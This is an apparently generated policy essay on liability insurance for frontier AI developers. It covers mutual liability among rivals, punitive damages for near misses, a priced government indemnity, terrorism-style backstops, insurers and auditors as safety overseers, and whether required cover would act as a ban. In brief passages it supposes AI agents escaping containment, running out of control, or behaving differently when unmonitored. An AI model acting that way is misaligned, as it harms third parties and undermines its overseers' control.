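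Friedman's main aim is to make developers watch each other. The $200 million precaution described earlier, which halves a 1% yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster, would save the developer itself only about $50 million a year. It would save the other four developers about $448 million a year between them, so they would gain by paying for it together. Each of the four would save about $112 million on average, so a typical one would not pay the whole $200 million alone.

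Developers would need an agreement, and Friedman suggests that the law exempt such agreements from antitrust rules. They would also need to know that the precaution was missing, but a developer has good reason to keep rivals away from its unreleased models, and rivals might use safety complaints to slow it down.

The scheme could also weaken a developer's own incentive to take care. Friedman's simplest safeguard is that the other developers pay only after the responsible one has run out of money. The responsible developer then still loses all $10 billion, so the precaution is worth the same $50 million to it. If the others started paying after it had lost $4 billion, the precaution would be worth only $20 million to it.

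Friedman nevertheless sees reasons to step in before bankruptcy. The failing company might be close to an important advance in safety, or its staff and technology might go to a less careful buyer or a foreign rival. To limit the harm to incentives, he suggests treating the other developers' payments as loans, or denying the company government grants and legal protections. He also relies on the formula that charges riskier developers more. But the formula uses computing power, model size and revenue, which measure a developer's size and would not fall if it took the $200 million precaution. The formula also sets what a developer owes for its rivals' disasters, so it does little to increase what the developer pays for its own.

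Even if the developer responsible for a loss pays first, a company that could be bankrupted by a rival's mistake has less reason to spend money protecting its future, because that future is less certain.

Friedman replies that developers who could not pay a full judgment already take too little care under ordinary law. His scheme moves the unpaid cost from victims to competitors, who understand the technology and would have a reason to act. This is an improvement if competitors can see what each other are doing. Otherwise, the scheme mainly compensates victims at the expense of careful developers. Competitors also owe nothing unless a court finds the developer that caused the harm liable.

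### Paying for a disaster that almost happened

Weil proposes punitive damages for near misses, so that developers would pay before a disaster happens. A jury would base the amount on the losses for which victims of such a disaster could never collect compensation.

Suppose an agent escapes during testing and does $20 million of damage to other companies' computers. Experts persuade the jury that one in every 1,000 such escapes would cause the $100 billion disaster, for which victims could collect only $10.5 billion. The jury awards $20 million for the actual damage and $89.5 million for the risk, which is one-thousandth of the uncollectable $89.5 billion.

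If the developer had ten such escapes a year, it would pay $895 million annually in punitive damages, which equals the expected harm it could not pay for. A $200 million precaution that halved the number of escapes would save it nearly $450 million, so it would take the precaution even though it could never pay for the disaster itself.

A developer might fix the flaw behind a small accident without making a catastrophe any less likely. Weil would therefore award these damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective way to prevent the accident would also reduce the risk of catastrophe.

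Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, raises four objections.

One objection is that calculating punitive damages from a disaster that did not happen would upend the law of punitive damages. US courts have never done this, and they normally reserve such damages for malicious or reckless conduct. Trout warns that the new rule would affect all of tort law and might violate the constitutional right to due process. Weil agrees that this is a lot to ask of judges, though he thinks they have the power to do it. He thinks legislatures are more likely to adopt the rule, and a statute could limit it to AI.

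But a statute would not settle the constitutional question. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards much above nine times the actual damages would be constitutional. The $89.5 million award is about four and a half times the actual damages. If the jury had thought that one escape in 100 would lead to disaster, the award would have been $895 million, or about 45 times the actual damages.

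Trout also doubts there will be enough small accidents related to the large ones. Weil (2024) largely concedes this in *The limits of liability*, writing that punitive damages for near misses will not reduce a risk that is unlikely to produce warning shots. A model that behaved well until it could do enormous damage would never cause the small accidents that the rule depends on. This is the most serious objection, because no change in the law could remove it.

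Trout's third complaint is that courts would make up the odds case by case. If one jury thinks the chance of disaster is 1 in 100 and another thinks it is 1 in 100,000, the awards for the same escape would be $895 million and $895,000. Weil wants technical safety researchers to help estimate the odds in advance. That would narrow the range, but researchers also disagree widely about them.

The last objection is that punitive damages come after a lawsuit and may not show a developer which change would have avoided them, so it might prefer to spend the money on lawyers. Weil proposes passing the law before the first accident and requiring insurance, so that an insurer charges the developer now for the risk of punitive damages. But the insurer would have to predict what juries will do, and its premium would reflect awards only up to the policy limit.

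In 2026 Trout and colleagues, with Weil among the contributors, listed limiting or banning punitive damages as one way to make AI liability easier to insure, but noted that Weil wants to expand such damages.

### A state indemnity with a price

Trout proposes instead that the government promise to pay for uninsurable disasters and charge developers for that promise. Every developer training a model above a certain size would pay a fee for each training run. An agency such as the Department of Homeland Security would estimate the cost of each kind of disaster, and the probabilities would come from a survey of experts, including the developers themselves.

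Suppose the government covered everything above the private policy, and the developer trained one large model a year. If the experts put the chance of the disaster at 1%, the fee would be 1% of $99.5 billion, or $995 million. If the developer took the precaution and the experts recognized that it had halved the risk, the fee would fall by about $498 million, which is more than the precaution's $200 million cost.

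The fee has this effect only if it falls when a developer takes the precaution. Trout criticizes the fees that nuclear plants once paid for federal indemnity, which were a fixed rate multiplied by the plant's maximum power. Operators could lower them only by building a smaller plant. Yet he recommends basing the AI fee on computing power, adjusted for how efficiently the developer uses it. That fee would have the same flaw unless the agency also assessed each developer individually. Trout mentions individual fees but does not explain how experts outside a company would learn enough to set one.

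To get honest answers from the survey, he would pay respondents using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method the psychologist Dražen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert answers the question and predicts how everyone else will answer. The method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than predicted.

Suppose 100 experts are asked whether the yearly chance of a disaster is above or below 1 in 1,000. Every expert predicts that 25% will say "above", but 40% do.

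| Answer | Predicted share | Actual share | Score for the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 | 25% | 40% | ln(40/25) = +0.47 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 75% | 60% | ln(60/75) = −0.22 |

The experts who said "above" earn more because their answer was surprisingly common. If experts' predictions differ, the method uses a geometric average of them. Each expert also gets a score for the accuracy of the prediction,

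a₁ ln(p₁/a₁) + a₂ ln(p₂/a₂)

where a₁ and a₂ are the actual shares for the two answers and p₁ and p₂ are the shares the expert predicted. A perfect prediction scores zero and every other prediction scores less. Here, predicting 25% and 75% costs 0.05.

Each expert does best by answering honestly, provided that most of the others do too, because people treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. An expert who has seen worrying test results will suspect that others have seen similar ones, and so will expect "above" to be more popular than the rest of the group predicts, and therefore to win. An expert who has seen reassuring results reasons the same way about "below".

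Developers have a reason to understate the risk because they pay the fee. Trout suggests making the rewards very large, or ignoring a developer's answers when calculating its own fee. But a developer whose answers affected only its rivals' fees would have a reason to exaggerate. Trout would therefore make sure most respondents were independent experts, fine developers that colluded and reward whistleblowers. He would also bar participants from running their own surveys of experts beforehand, because the method depends on people predicting from private knowledge.

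The survey would let developers reveal what their secret test results imply about the risk without publishing them. However, it rewards experts according to one another's answers, and nobody compares those answers with the true odds. If most experts made the same mistake, honest respondents would be paid for repeating it. Trout says the available studies agree with the theory but more tests are needed.

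He would spend part of the revenue on safety research through a matching formula called quadratic financing. The government tops up each project so that its total equals the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If one developer gives a project $5 million, the government adds nothing. If five developers give $1 million each, the government adds $20 million, for a total of $25 million. The formula directs more money to research that the whole industry finds useful, but a company could also get a larger match by posing as several. Weil agrees that liability alone will not produce enough safety research, and suggests prizes and public subsidies.

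The government could also pay for disasters and rely on penalties to keep companies careful. It indemnifies contractors that run the Department of Energy's nuclear facilities against all liability up to $16.6 billion per accident. In return, the department can fine them for safety violations, and their employees can face criminal charges for knowingly and willfully breaking the rules.

### The terrorism backstop

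The September 11 attacks led Congress to create a different kind of guarantee. Trout and colleagues estimate that the attacks cost about $150 billion in today's money, including lost output, of which only $42 billion was property damage. When insurers withdrew terrorism cover, some companies could no longer meet the insurance conditions in their bank loans.

Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, insurers must offer terrorism cover to businesses, and the government shares the cost of large attacks. Under the terms Congress set in 2019, which run to the end of 2027, the government pays only if insured losses reach $200 million. Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the relevant kinds of insurance. The government then pays 80% of the insurer's remaining losses, until total losses reach $100 billion in a year.

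If an AI disaster caused $100 billion of insured losses and the insurers' deductibles came to $20 billion, the government would pay 80% of the remaining $80 billion, or $64 billion. The Treasury can recover some of the money later through surcharges on business policies. Unlike the nuclear system, this one helps the insurers of the people harmed. It doesn't limit what a responsible company owes or require the company to buy insurance.

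Insurers pay nothing in advance for the promise. Trout and colleagues call it a straight subsidy and cite a 2011 study by Erwann Michel-Kerjan and Paul Raschky as evidence that it has caused moral hazard. They do not say how large the effect was, and one study of terrorism insurance is weak evidence of how AI developers would behave.

There is reason to expect a free government backstop to weaken AI developers' incentive to prevent disasters. Suppose an insurer sells a developer a $50 billion policy, and the government offers to pay 80% of any loss above $10 billion for free. A disaster that used up the whole policy would then cost the insurer $18 billion instead of $50 billion. Halving a 1% annual chance of that disaster would save the insurer an average of $90 million a year, instead of $250 million. If the insurer passes on the saving as a discount, the discount would be too small to justify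 a precaution that costs the developer $200 million a year. The problem could be worse than with terrorism insurance, because a developer decides how to train and test its models, whereas a building's owner does not decide whether terrorists attack.

The moral hazard would remain even if the government promised nothing. Trout argues that governments cannot credibly refuse to help victims or rescue an important industry after a disaster, so developers already have a free guarantee of uncertain size. A written promise would let the government charge for that guarantee. Trout and colleagues add that the government could demand better security or more openness in return, and could give insurers summary scores from classified tests of dangerous abilities. They also report that the nuclear program has made the government a modest profit, but this does not show that the government charged enough,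 because no accident has exceeded the nuclear industry's first layer of cover.

### Calls for a government backstop for AI

Hindustan Times reported in October 2026 that some industry officials had called for the US government to provide a liability backstop for AI. The report does not specify an amount or what developers would offer in return. A backstop would serve the industry's interests, since developers want protection from ruinous lawsuits and insurers want a limit on their losses.

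Not everyone accepts that the danger justifies new arrangements. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reports that some industry figures have called AIUC's warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell AI insurance.

The Trump administration has embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, according to Eastland. Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance* reports that some people in government and the industry oppose a liability shield for developers because they think the threat of lawsuits makes companies manage risk. It also reports that Congress is unlikely to settle the question soon.

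A government backstop need not make a developer less careful. If the government paid only after the developer had exhausted its insurance and its own $10 billion, the developer would have as much to lose as it does now. If the government paid everything above the $500 million policy, the developer would keep its $10 billion and have much less reason to be careful, unless a fee or penalty replaced the threat of losing that money. Anyone proposing a backstop should therefore state at what level of loss the government would start paying and what developers would pay for the cover.

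### When nobody is left to compensate

All these ways of paying victims fail if the disaster kills everyone. No court would award damages, no rival would pay a share, and Trout points out that a government could not keep its promise either. Developers would not have to pay afterwards, so a promise to pay would not make them more careful.

Only a charge that comes before extinction could affect a developer's behavior. Weil's punitive damages could do this if smaller accidents came first. Trout's fee does not require an accident. For extinction, the fee would be a tax on risk rather than an insurance premium, because there would be nobody to insure, but it can discourage dangerous training and raise money for safety research.

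The size of the tax would depend almost entirely on the probability of catastrophe. At $10 million per life, the deaths of all 340 million Americans would be a loss of $3.4 quadrillion. A developer whose training run had a 1 in a million chance of causing that loss would owe $3.4 billion, about two weeks of Anthropic's revenue. But the median expert in a 2023 survey that Friedman cites put the chance that AI causes an extinction-level event at 5%. Spread evenly over a century, that is 0.05% a year, and the tax on the whole industry would be $1.7 trillion a year, far more than the industry earns.

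## Insurers as overseers of safety

Supporters of an insurance requirement expect insurers to make developers safer, as well as pay after a disaster, because insurers would have billions of dollars at stake. But cover also weakens developers' own incentive to take care, so insurance reduces harm only if insurers' work on prevention outweighs this moral hazard.

An insurer can inspect a customer's security, charge less for safer practices, refuse to sell until the customer fixes a weakness, and reject claims from a customer that broke the policy's conditions. It can also pay for safety research or lobby for stricter laws. The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue defend this role in an article for the Cato Institute. They argue partly that government regulators usually have no better information than insurers and earn nothing extra for doing the job well. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel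 Schwarcz, also law professors, named the idea the "regulation thesis" and criticized it in 2022.

### Measuring the net effect

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* turns the dispute into a simple model:

1. Work out how careful the developer would be if it expected to pay for all the harm it caused and judged the risk correctly.
2. Subtract the effect of whatever distorts its choices, such as the prospect of bankruptcy, a race with rivals or overconfidence. The result is how careful an uninsured developer is in practice.
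3. Subtract the moral hazard that cover creates, which grows with the policy's limit.
4. Add the effect of everything the insurer does to prevent losses.

Insurance has made the developer safer if step 4 gives a higher result than step 2. Suppose that a developer ought to spend $500 million a year on safety.

| Yearly spending on safety | With a weak insurer | With a strong insurer |
|---|---|---|
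| What the developer ought to spend | $500 million | $500 million |
| What it spends without insurance | $200 million | $200 million |
| What it would spend with cover and no oversight | $120 million | $120 million |
| What it spends with cover and oversight | $180 million | $260 million |
| Net effect of insurance | −$20 million | +$60 million |

The weak insurer's inspections add $60 million of safety spending, but the developer still spends $20 million less than it would with no insurance. Much of the skeptics' case is that insurers' safety work only offsets the drop in safety effort that their own cover causes. Abraham and Schwarcz even object to counting deductibles as a safety tool, because a deductible is just the uninsured part of the loss. Trout replies that small deductibles can change behavior by more than their size suggests.

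Oversight by an insurer can improve safety spending only if the developer would otherwise have spent the wrong amount. A developer that already spent the right amount would gain nothing from oversight and might spend less once insured. Trout therefore expects insurance to help least with faulty products, because the risk of losing customers and reputation already gives sellers a reason to be careful, and most with rare catastrophes that harm third parties.

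The size of the moral hazard depends on how much of the developer's own money the policy replaces. A rich developer with $2 billion of cover would lose little in a $2 billion accident. In a $100 billion accident, the policy would pay only 2%, so the developer's incentive to prevent one would be almost unchanged. For developers that could pay for the damage themselves, an insurance requirement would therefore create the most moral hazard for accidents that cost about as much as the policy limit.

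### Fire, cars, pollution and nuclear power

Insurers have long been involved in safety. In 1894 US fire insurers backed a laboratory to test electrical equipment, then a new and poorly understood cause of fires. It became Underwriters Laboratories (UL), whose mark now appears on billions of products. Fire underwriters founded the National Fire Protection Association two years later. According to CSIS, state and local governments almost always adopt the model codes that this association and another private body write, because insurers reinforce the codes through their grading and pricing.

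These histories show that insurers can spread good practice, but they do not compare insured towns with uninsured ones. Fires were also common enough for insurers to learn which wiring burned, whereas an insurer of AI catastrophes would have no such record of past losses.

Evidence from car insurance is mixed. Insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which publishes crash ratings, and they lobbied for compulsory airbags. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, says that insurers contributed to a 90% fall in deaths per mile during the twentieth century, though better roads, medicine and government rules also contributed. However, a 2004 study of car insurance and traffic deaths by Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found strong evidence of moral hazard. More recently, Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman studied drivers who let their insurer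 monitor them in return for a possible discount. These drivers were already safer than average, and became 30% safer when monitored. This is the most encouraging of these results, but the drivers were volunteers and their insurer could record every journey.

Studies of pollution fit Trout's model fairly well. Insurance against small, frequent pollution sometimes seems to make companies less careful, while insurance against large leaks and oil spills seems to make them more careful. But some of this research compares private insurers with public clean-up funds, which can charge careful and careless companies the same. Private insurers can improve on such funds more easily than on no insurance at all.

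Nuclear power is the example closest to what supporters want for AI. American Nuclear Insurers has nuclear engineers on its permanent staff and sets surcharges for badly run plants using an inspection score called the Engineering Rating Factor. Trout reports that critical safety incidents at US plants have fallen more than tenfold and gives insurers a good share of the credit.

The insurers' contribution to the fall in incidents is hard to measure, because government inspectors and the industry's own safety institute were also pressing plants to improve after Three Mile Island. The match between the insurers' scores and the regulator's reports suggests that the insurers' engineers can recognize a badly run plant, but not that the surcharge makes plants improve. Trout takes most of these facts from research by John Gudgel, and the record covers a single insurer with no competitor.

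### What cyber insurers did for security

Skeptics draw mainly on cyber insurance. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) describe how the Department of Homeland Security gathered experts in October 2012 to ask how to expand the market. Officials hoped that insurers would learn from claims which defenses worked and reward customers who adopted them. The market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff argue that it did little to improve customers' security.

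They blame several obstacles. Companies kept most attacks secret, so insurers lacked data, and attackers changed tactics faster than insurers could study them. Insurers also relied on questionnaires instead of technical inspections, so a customer could truthfully report that it encrypted its data even if it had done so badly. Because premiums were crude, customers had no reason to expect better security to save them money.

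Insurers also found that hiring lawyers could cost less than preventing harm. A liability insurer saves money whenever its customer owes less, whether because the customer caused less harm or because victims cannot prove negligence. According to Trout, after some breaches insurers supplied lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the customer, to avoid creating written evidence of negligence. The customer then learned less about how to prevent the next attack. An AI insurer could do the same after a containment failure. Strict liability would weaken this incentive because victims would not need to prove negligence, and mandatory incident reports would make the facts harder to hide.

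Defenders of cyber insurers point to multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with making such safeguards standard. Trout adds that cyber insurers now scan customers' systems continuously, with help from the big cloud companies. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers sometimes require multi-factor authentication, but say insurers struggle to check that customers use it properly, for example on old accounts.

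Neither side compares breaches at insured companies with breaches at similar uninsured ones. Schwarcz and Wolff offer a historical account, which is not independent of the 2022 critique because Schwarcz co-wrote both. Trout works for an AI insurer. However, insurers did take many years to require basic, well-understood defenses. That gives little reason to expect a quick start with frontier AI, where experts still disagree about which safeguards work.

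A frontier developer might get more attention from its insurer than the typical cyber customer does, because an insurer could afford to send engineers to five companies with very large policies. Schwarcz and Wolff think insurers competing in a fast-growing market will avoid that expense.

### Why competing insurers spend too little on prevention

Competition gives an insurer a reason to leave safety work to others, because its rivals share the benefits of any research it funds. Suppose three insurers each cover a third of frontier developers' liability, and a $30 million study of how to contain AI agents would cut their combined claims by $60 million. Each insurer would save $20 million, so none would pay for the study alone. A single insurer covering every developer would save the full $60 million, so it would pay for the study.

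Insurers also have less reason to pay for safety improvements because customers can leave. Suppose an insurer could spend $15 million to improve a developer's security, which would cut expected claims from $20 million a year to $12 million for the next ten years. The work would save $80 million in expected claims, but at the first renewal a rival that had spent nothing could offer a premium based on the lower figure, and the original insurer would have to match it. The original insurer could count on only one year's saving, $8 million, so it would not pay for the work.

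Car insurers shared the cost of safety research by jointly funding the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is easier for a few large companies to do than for millions of drivers. Swiss research cited in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* found that public monopolies insuring buildings invested more in prevention than competing insurers did. When insurers compete on price, they have less money for inspections and less power to impose conditions on customers.

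A single insurer creates a different problem under negligence liability. Courts often judge whether a company took reasonable care by what the rest of its industry does. An insurer covering the whole industry could therefore lose money by funding research that raises the standard, since every customer that fell short would then be easier to sue. It would want laggards to catch up with ordinary practice but might not want ordinary practice to improve. Trout gives this as another reason to prefer strict liability.

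Ronen Avraham and Ariel Porat argue in *The Dark Side of Insurance* (2023) that insurers need risk to stay in business, so they may try to preserve or even increase it. Other scholars dispute this. A legal duty to buy cover should make this behaviour less likely, because developers would remain customers even after they became safer. Most of the premium on a $2 billion policy would probably pay for the capital the insurer must hold to back it, so the insurer would lose little income if the developer's risk fell.

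### Insurers or paid auditors

Several US proposals would have licensed auditors, rather than insurers, check developers. The state would set safety outcomes and license private bodies, often called independent verification organizations, to certify that developers meet them. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, developed the idea as "regulatory markets." Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, argues for a version that the nonprofit Fathom has turned into a model law. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire such auditors. Connecticut has passed a pilot program with up to five auditors, whose certificates would help a developer in court but not fully protect it.

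Weil compares auditors whom developers choose and pay to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies issuing securities could choose the agency most likely to rate them favorably. The problem is worse if a certificate also protects the developer from lawsuits, because the developer then needs to do only what earns the certificate. An insurer that covers an unsafe developer may have to pay for the damage, so it has a reason to keep monitoring the developer for as long as the policy runs.

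Defenders of auditors reply that the state could revoke the licenses of lenient auditors. Weil answers that to catch them, the government would need the technical expertise it was relying on auditors to provide. This objection is fair but not decisive, because a regulator that couldn't inspect every model itself could still spot-check a few audits, or choose the auditor and pay it from fees on developers. Choosing the auditor would remove the main conflict of interest that Weil describes.

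UL is the defenders' favorite example of a private certifier that works even though manufacturers pay it. Weil responds that UL built its reputation while it answered to insurers, and that its arrangement survives today because people who buy a toaster could be burned by it, so they look for the UL mark. A rogue AI agent could attack a company that never bought anything from its developer, which makes UL a weak precedent for auditors of catastrophic risk.

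The best argument for using auditors is that insurers would be poorly placed to do some of the work. Auditors can examine the danger of an engineered pandemic even if no insurer would cover a meaningful part of the loss, and they can start before an insurance market exists. Developers would choose their insurers, just as they would their auditors, and because disasters are rare, a lenient insurer could go a long time before losing money on claims.

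The two approaches can be combined. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* says that insurers now selling AI liability cover lack independent evaluations of the models, which auditors could provide. Weil would let insurers hire outside evaluators, who would answer to a company that loses money if they are wrong. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers use audits against recognized standards when deciding whom to cover. Weil and Bri Treece of Fathom both contributed to their report. If insurers chose the auditors, developers would lose most of their ability to shop for a lenient one. A regulator would still have to commission audits of dangers that no policy covers.

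### Two ways to write the requirement

The details of the law would affect how much insurers did. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* contrasts two versions.

| | Broad and shallow | Narrow and deep |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and businesses that deploy AI | A few developers at the frontier |
| What the policy covers | A wide range of harms, including small and frequent ones | Named catastrophes |
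| Limit | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers may exclude catastrophes | Insurers may not exclude the named ones, such as biological attacks or the failure of critical infrastructure |
| Who may sell it | Any insurer, including the developer's own captive | Outside insurers with a financial-strength rating of about A or better |

Trout expects the broad version to attract insurers easily and change little. Several would compete for the new market, offer small limits and learn about the risk from claims. They would exclude catastrophes wherever the law allowed, and the richest developers would use captives, which are insurers they own themselves. Even if the law banned exclusions, catastrophes would be one item in a large bundle of risks. An industry insider told Trout that at best an insurer might set up a working group on catastrophes, and at worst it would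 give the job to someone who was already too busy.

Insurers can spend more on inspecting developers that buy larger policies. At a premium rate of 6%, a $100 million policy brings in $6 million a year and a $2 billion policy brings in $120 million. An insurer that spent 5% of its premiums on inspection would have $300,000 a year for the smaller customer, enough for one or two engineers, and $6 million for the larger one, enough for a permanent team.

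Under the narrow version, an insurer could not wait for claims before acting, because the first one might cost $2 billion. Trout thinks it would have to study in advance how a disaster could happen and insist on safeguards. Since ordinary insurers would probably not sell this much cover, he expects a single specialist to emerge, either a mutual or a compulsory pool. Developers could lend it engineers, as nuclear companies have done. They would bring scarce knowledge, but might hesitate to criticize an employer they expected to return to.

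Nobody has tried either version with AI, and the forecasts rest on economic theory, experience in other industries and Trout's conversations with insurers. Still, the central idea that a few large policies get more scrutiny than many small ones has support beyond his account, since researchers who studied flood insurance for German businesses reached a similar conclusion.

Under the narrow version, an insurer that covered only catastrophes might go decades without a claim, so its engineers would rarely find out whether the safeguards they demanded worked. The broad version would produce many small claims, some caused by the same failures of containment or security that could lead to a disaster. The narrow version would work better if its insurer also received reports of smaller incidents, including those that other insurers paid for.

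### The insurer's small share of the worst losses

Even a $2 billion policy is small next to the disasters that people fear most from AI. It would cover 0.2% of the harm from a $1 trillion disaster. The insurer would lose the same amount in a $2 billion accident, which affects the precautions it has reason to demand.

| What the precaution does | Society saves on average each year | The insurer saves |
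|---|---|---|
| Halves a 1% yearly chance of a $2 billion accident | $10 million | $10 million |
| Halves a 0.1% yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster | $500 million | $1 million |
| Keeps a disaster with a 0.1% yearly chance to $10 billion instead of $1 trillion | $990 million | Nothing |

An insurer guided by its own losses would first demand the precaution in the top row. It would have no financial interest in the precaution in the bottom row, such as a system that shuts down a runaway agent before the damage spreads, because it would pay its full policy limit either way. Weil accepts that for the most extreme disasters an insurer would have no more at stake than a paid auditor.

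He replies that the same precautions prevent both kinds of loss. Better protection against model theft, stronger containment and closer monitoring of agents would reduce ordinary claims and make the worst disasters less likely. His example is the failed containment behind the Hugging Face break-in.

The reply is plausible for these precautions, but insurers may still demand too little of them despite the overlap. Suppose one containment system delivered the savings in both of the top two rows. It would be worth $510 million a year to society and $11 million to the insurer. The insurer would press for a system costing $8 million but not for a more thorough one costing $50 million.

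Some precautions against catastrophe would prevent few ordinary claims. If a developer held back a model because it could help someone design a pathogen, the decision could be very valuable, but it would save the insurer almost nothing if the model would have caused few accidents. Tests for whether a model behaves differently when there are no signs of monitoring might also prevent few claims. Weil limits punitive damages for near misses because he recognizes that preventing accidents and preventing catastrophes can diverge, though one incident isn't enough to tell how often they do.

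A large general insurer could lose more than the policy limit in an AI disaster, because it also covers hospitals, shops and factories and might pay them far more than $2 billion. A compulsory pool of such insurers would have the same exposure, but an independent specialist would not. A mutual would have a different reason to care about safety, because the developers that own it would all suffer if one developer's disaster turned the public against AI. All of these potential losses would be far smaller than the full cost of a trillion-dollar disaster.

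### Private oversight and public regulation

If insurers appear to be managing the risk, governments may delay building the ability to manage it themselves. Schwarcz and Wolff think this happened with cybersecurity. In 2022, the United States passed a law to have the government collect data on attacks, ten years after the roundtable whose participants hoped insurers would collect it. Schwarcz and Wolff want regulators to start now by requiring AI companies to report harms and carry out audits and tests.

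Trout calls the worry well founded but argues that private and public oversight can reinforce each other. Private rules tend to work better when companies fear that the government will step in if those rules fail. Insurers can also try out a safeguard before lawmakers require it of everyone, as they did with airbags. He is less worried that insurers will lobby to limit developers' liability, because a study of the major US tort reforms of the 1970s and 1980s found surprisingly little evidence that the insurance lobby had much influence.

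Under Weil's proposal, insurance could displace public oversight even if nobody intended it. He counts it as an advantage that the government would need no expertise in AI, because it would only set the minimum cover and check that insurers were solvent and followed ordinary rules of conduct. But he also wants public oversight of the most extreme risks, which would require officials who understand the models. A legislature that adopted the insurance requirement because it was cheap to run might never hire those officials.

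American Nuclear Insurers works alongside a regulator that has its own inspectors and can shut down a plant, so the nuclear example does not support leaving oversight to insurers. Nuclear insurance would not be a precedent for an AI law that required insurance and also protected insured developers from other safety rules.

Mandatory incident reporting is the easiest place to start, since both sides of the argument want it. Schwarcz and Wolff think regulators need the data, and Trout and colleagues recommend compulsory disclosure of severe incidents so that insurers can learn from them too. Such a rule would be useful even if no insurer ever sold a developer a $2 billion policy.

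## Whether unavailable cover would amount to a ban

If a law required frontier developers to carry $2 billion of cover and no insurer would sell it, the result could be a de facto ban, in which an activity stays legal but stops because nobody can meet the conditions for doing it. CSIS argues that for many businesses, perhaps most, an activity they cannot insure is already "effectively prohibited", because customers routinely refuse to deal with uninsured suppliers.

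Frontier developers are an exception. They have trained their models with very little cover against catastrophes, so missing insurance would stop them only if a law made it a condition. The argument that an insurance requirement would ban frontier AI therefore needs four premises:

1. The law forbids frontier training without the required cover.
2. Nobody sells that cover.
3. The law accepts no substitute, such as a trust fund or a captive.
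4. Developers cannot train abroad or keep their models below the law's threshold.

If all four are true, frontier training stops. If any of them is false, at least some developers can continue.

### Testing the premises at four sums

Whether anybody sells the cover, and whether anything could replace it, depends mostly on how much the law requires.

| Required cover | Does anybody sell it? | Who could post a substitute? | Result if the law bars substitutes |
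|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | Probably, at a high price | Most large developers | Training continues, except at companies that cannot afford the premium |
| $2 billion | Not now | The richest developers | Training stops until a mutual or a compulsory pool exists |
| $20 billion | No | A handful at most | Training stops, probably for years |
| Unlimited | No | Nobody | Training stops |

OpenAI reportedly had about $300 million of cover in 2025. If a law required cover for disasters such as attacks on power grids, developers would need new policies, because existing ones usually exclude them. But a few large insurers might sell a few hundred million dollars of such cover, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*. So the argument that a $300 million requirement would amount to a de facto ban is weak.

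The argument that unavailable cover would amount to a ban is much stronger if developers must carry $2 billion. CSIS says that specialist AI policies are capped at $25 million to $50 million per customer, so a developer would need 40 to 80 insurers, each selling it the maximum. Trout expects the market to fail well below $2 billion. But even his strict version of the requirement, which bars captives, would allow a mutual, and five developers could start one by contributing $400 million each. Developers could therefore end the shortage themselves, although a new mutual would need regulators' approval and time to earn a strong rating.

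A $20 billion requirement would exceed the US nuclear industry's two layers of cover for a single accident, which EBSCO puts at about $16 billion. Anthropic, with about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, could put $20 billion in trust instead if the law allowed it, but most developers could not.

Requiring unlimited cover would amount to a ban, whatever the drafters intended. Britain requires drivers to have unlimited cover for injuries, and insurers sell it because the damage a car can do is limited. Nobody can name a similar limit for a frontier model. Developers could still owe unlimited damages, as Weil wants, while having to insure only the first $2 billion.

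If the law required cover only before a model's release, developers without it could go on training new models, using them internally and selling the old ones. Even if the law required cover for training, a company with tens of billions in revenue might pay a fine of $1 million a day, or $365 million a year, and carry on. Only a court order, a refused license or criminal charges would reliably stop it.

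A developer could escape one US state's rule on training by renting computers in another state. Moving abroad would be much harder, because the developer would need chips, power and staff there, and the US government can restrict what crosses the border. CSIS notes that the Trump administration has already used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models. A law on selling models, wherever developers trained them, would also apply to foreign companies.

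A threshold based on computing power covers less over time as training methods improve. Suppose the law covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and developers' methods become twice as efficient each year. A model that needs 4 × 10²⁶ operations today would need only 10²⁶ in two years and would escape the requirement. The ban would then delay models of that ability by about two years, unless lawmakers kept lowering the threshold.

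### What a premium costs and what a refusal costs

Expensive cover and unavailable cover are different problems, though debates about a de facto ban often treat them as one. The difference matters a great deal for the richest developers, who could afford even a high premium. At a rate of 10%, the top of Trout's range, a $2 billion policy costs $200 million a year. That was about 0.4% of the $47 billion annualized revenue that Anthropic reported in May 2026, and less than one day's revenue by the end of October, when annualized revenue was $81 billion.

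| Required cover | Premium at 10% | Share of revenue, developer earning $81 billion | Share of revenue, developer earning $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $30 million | 0.04% | 30% |
| $2 billion | $200 million | 0.25% | 200% |
| $20 billion | $2 billion | 2.5% | 2,000% |

The premium would barely affect the richer company at any of these sums, but at $2 billion it would shut down the smaller one, even if insurers were eager to sell. An insurance requirement could therefore amount to a ban for small developers even when cover is available.

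Being refused cover would hurt the richer company far more than paying the premium. If a month without training cost it 1% of a year's revenue, it would lose $810 million, four times the premium. According to Hindustan Times, the head of one AI insurer told the Wall Street Journal that the biggest companies want billions of dollars of cover and can afford it, so their obstacle is a lack of supply.

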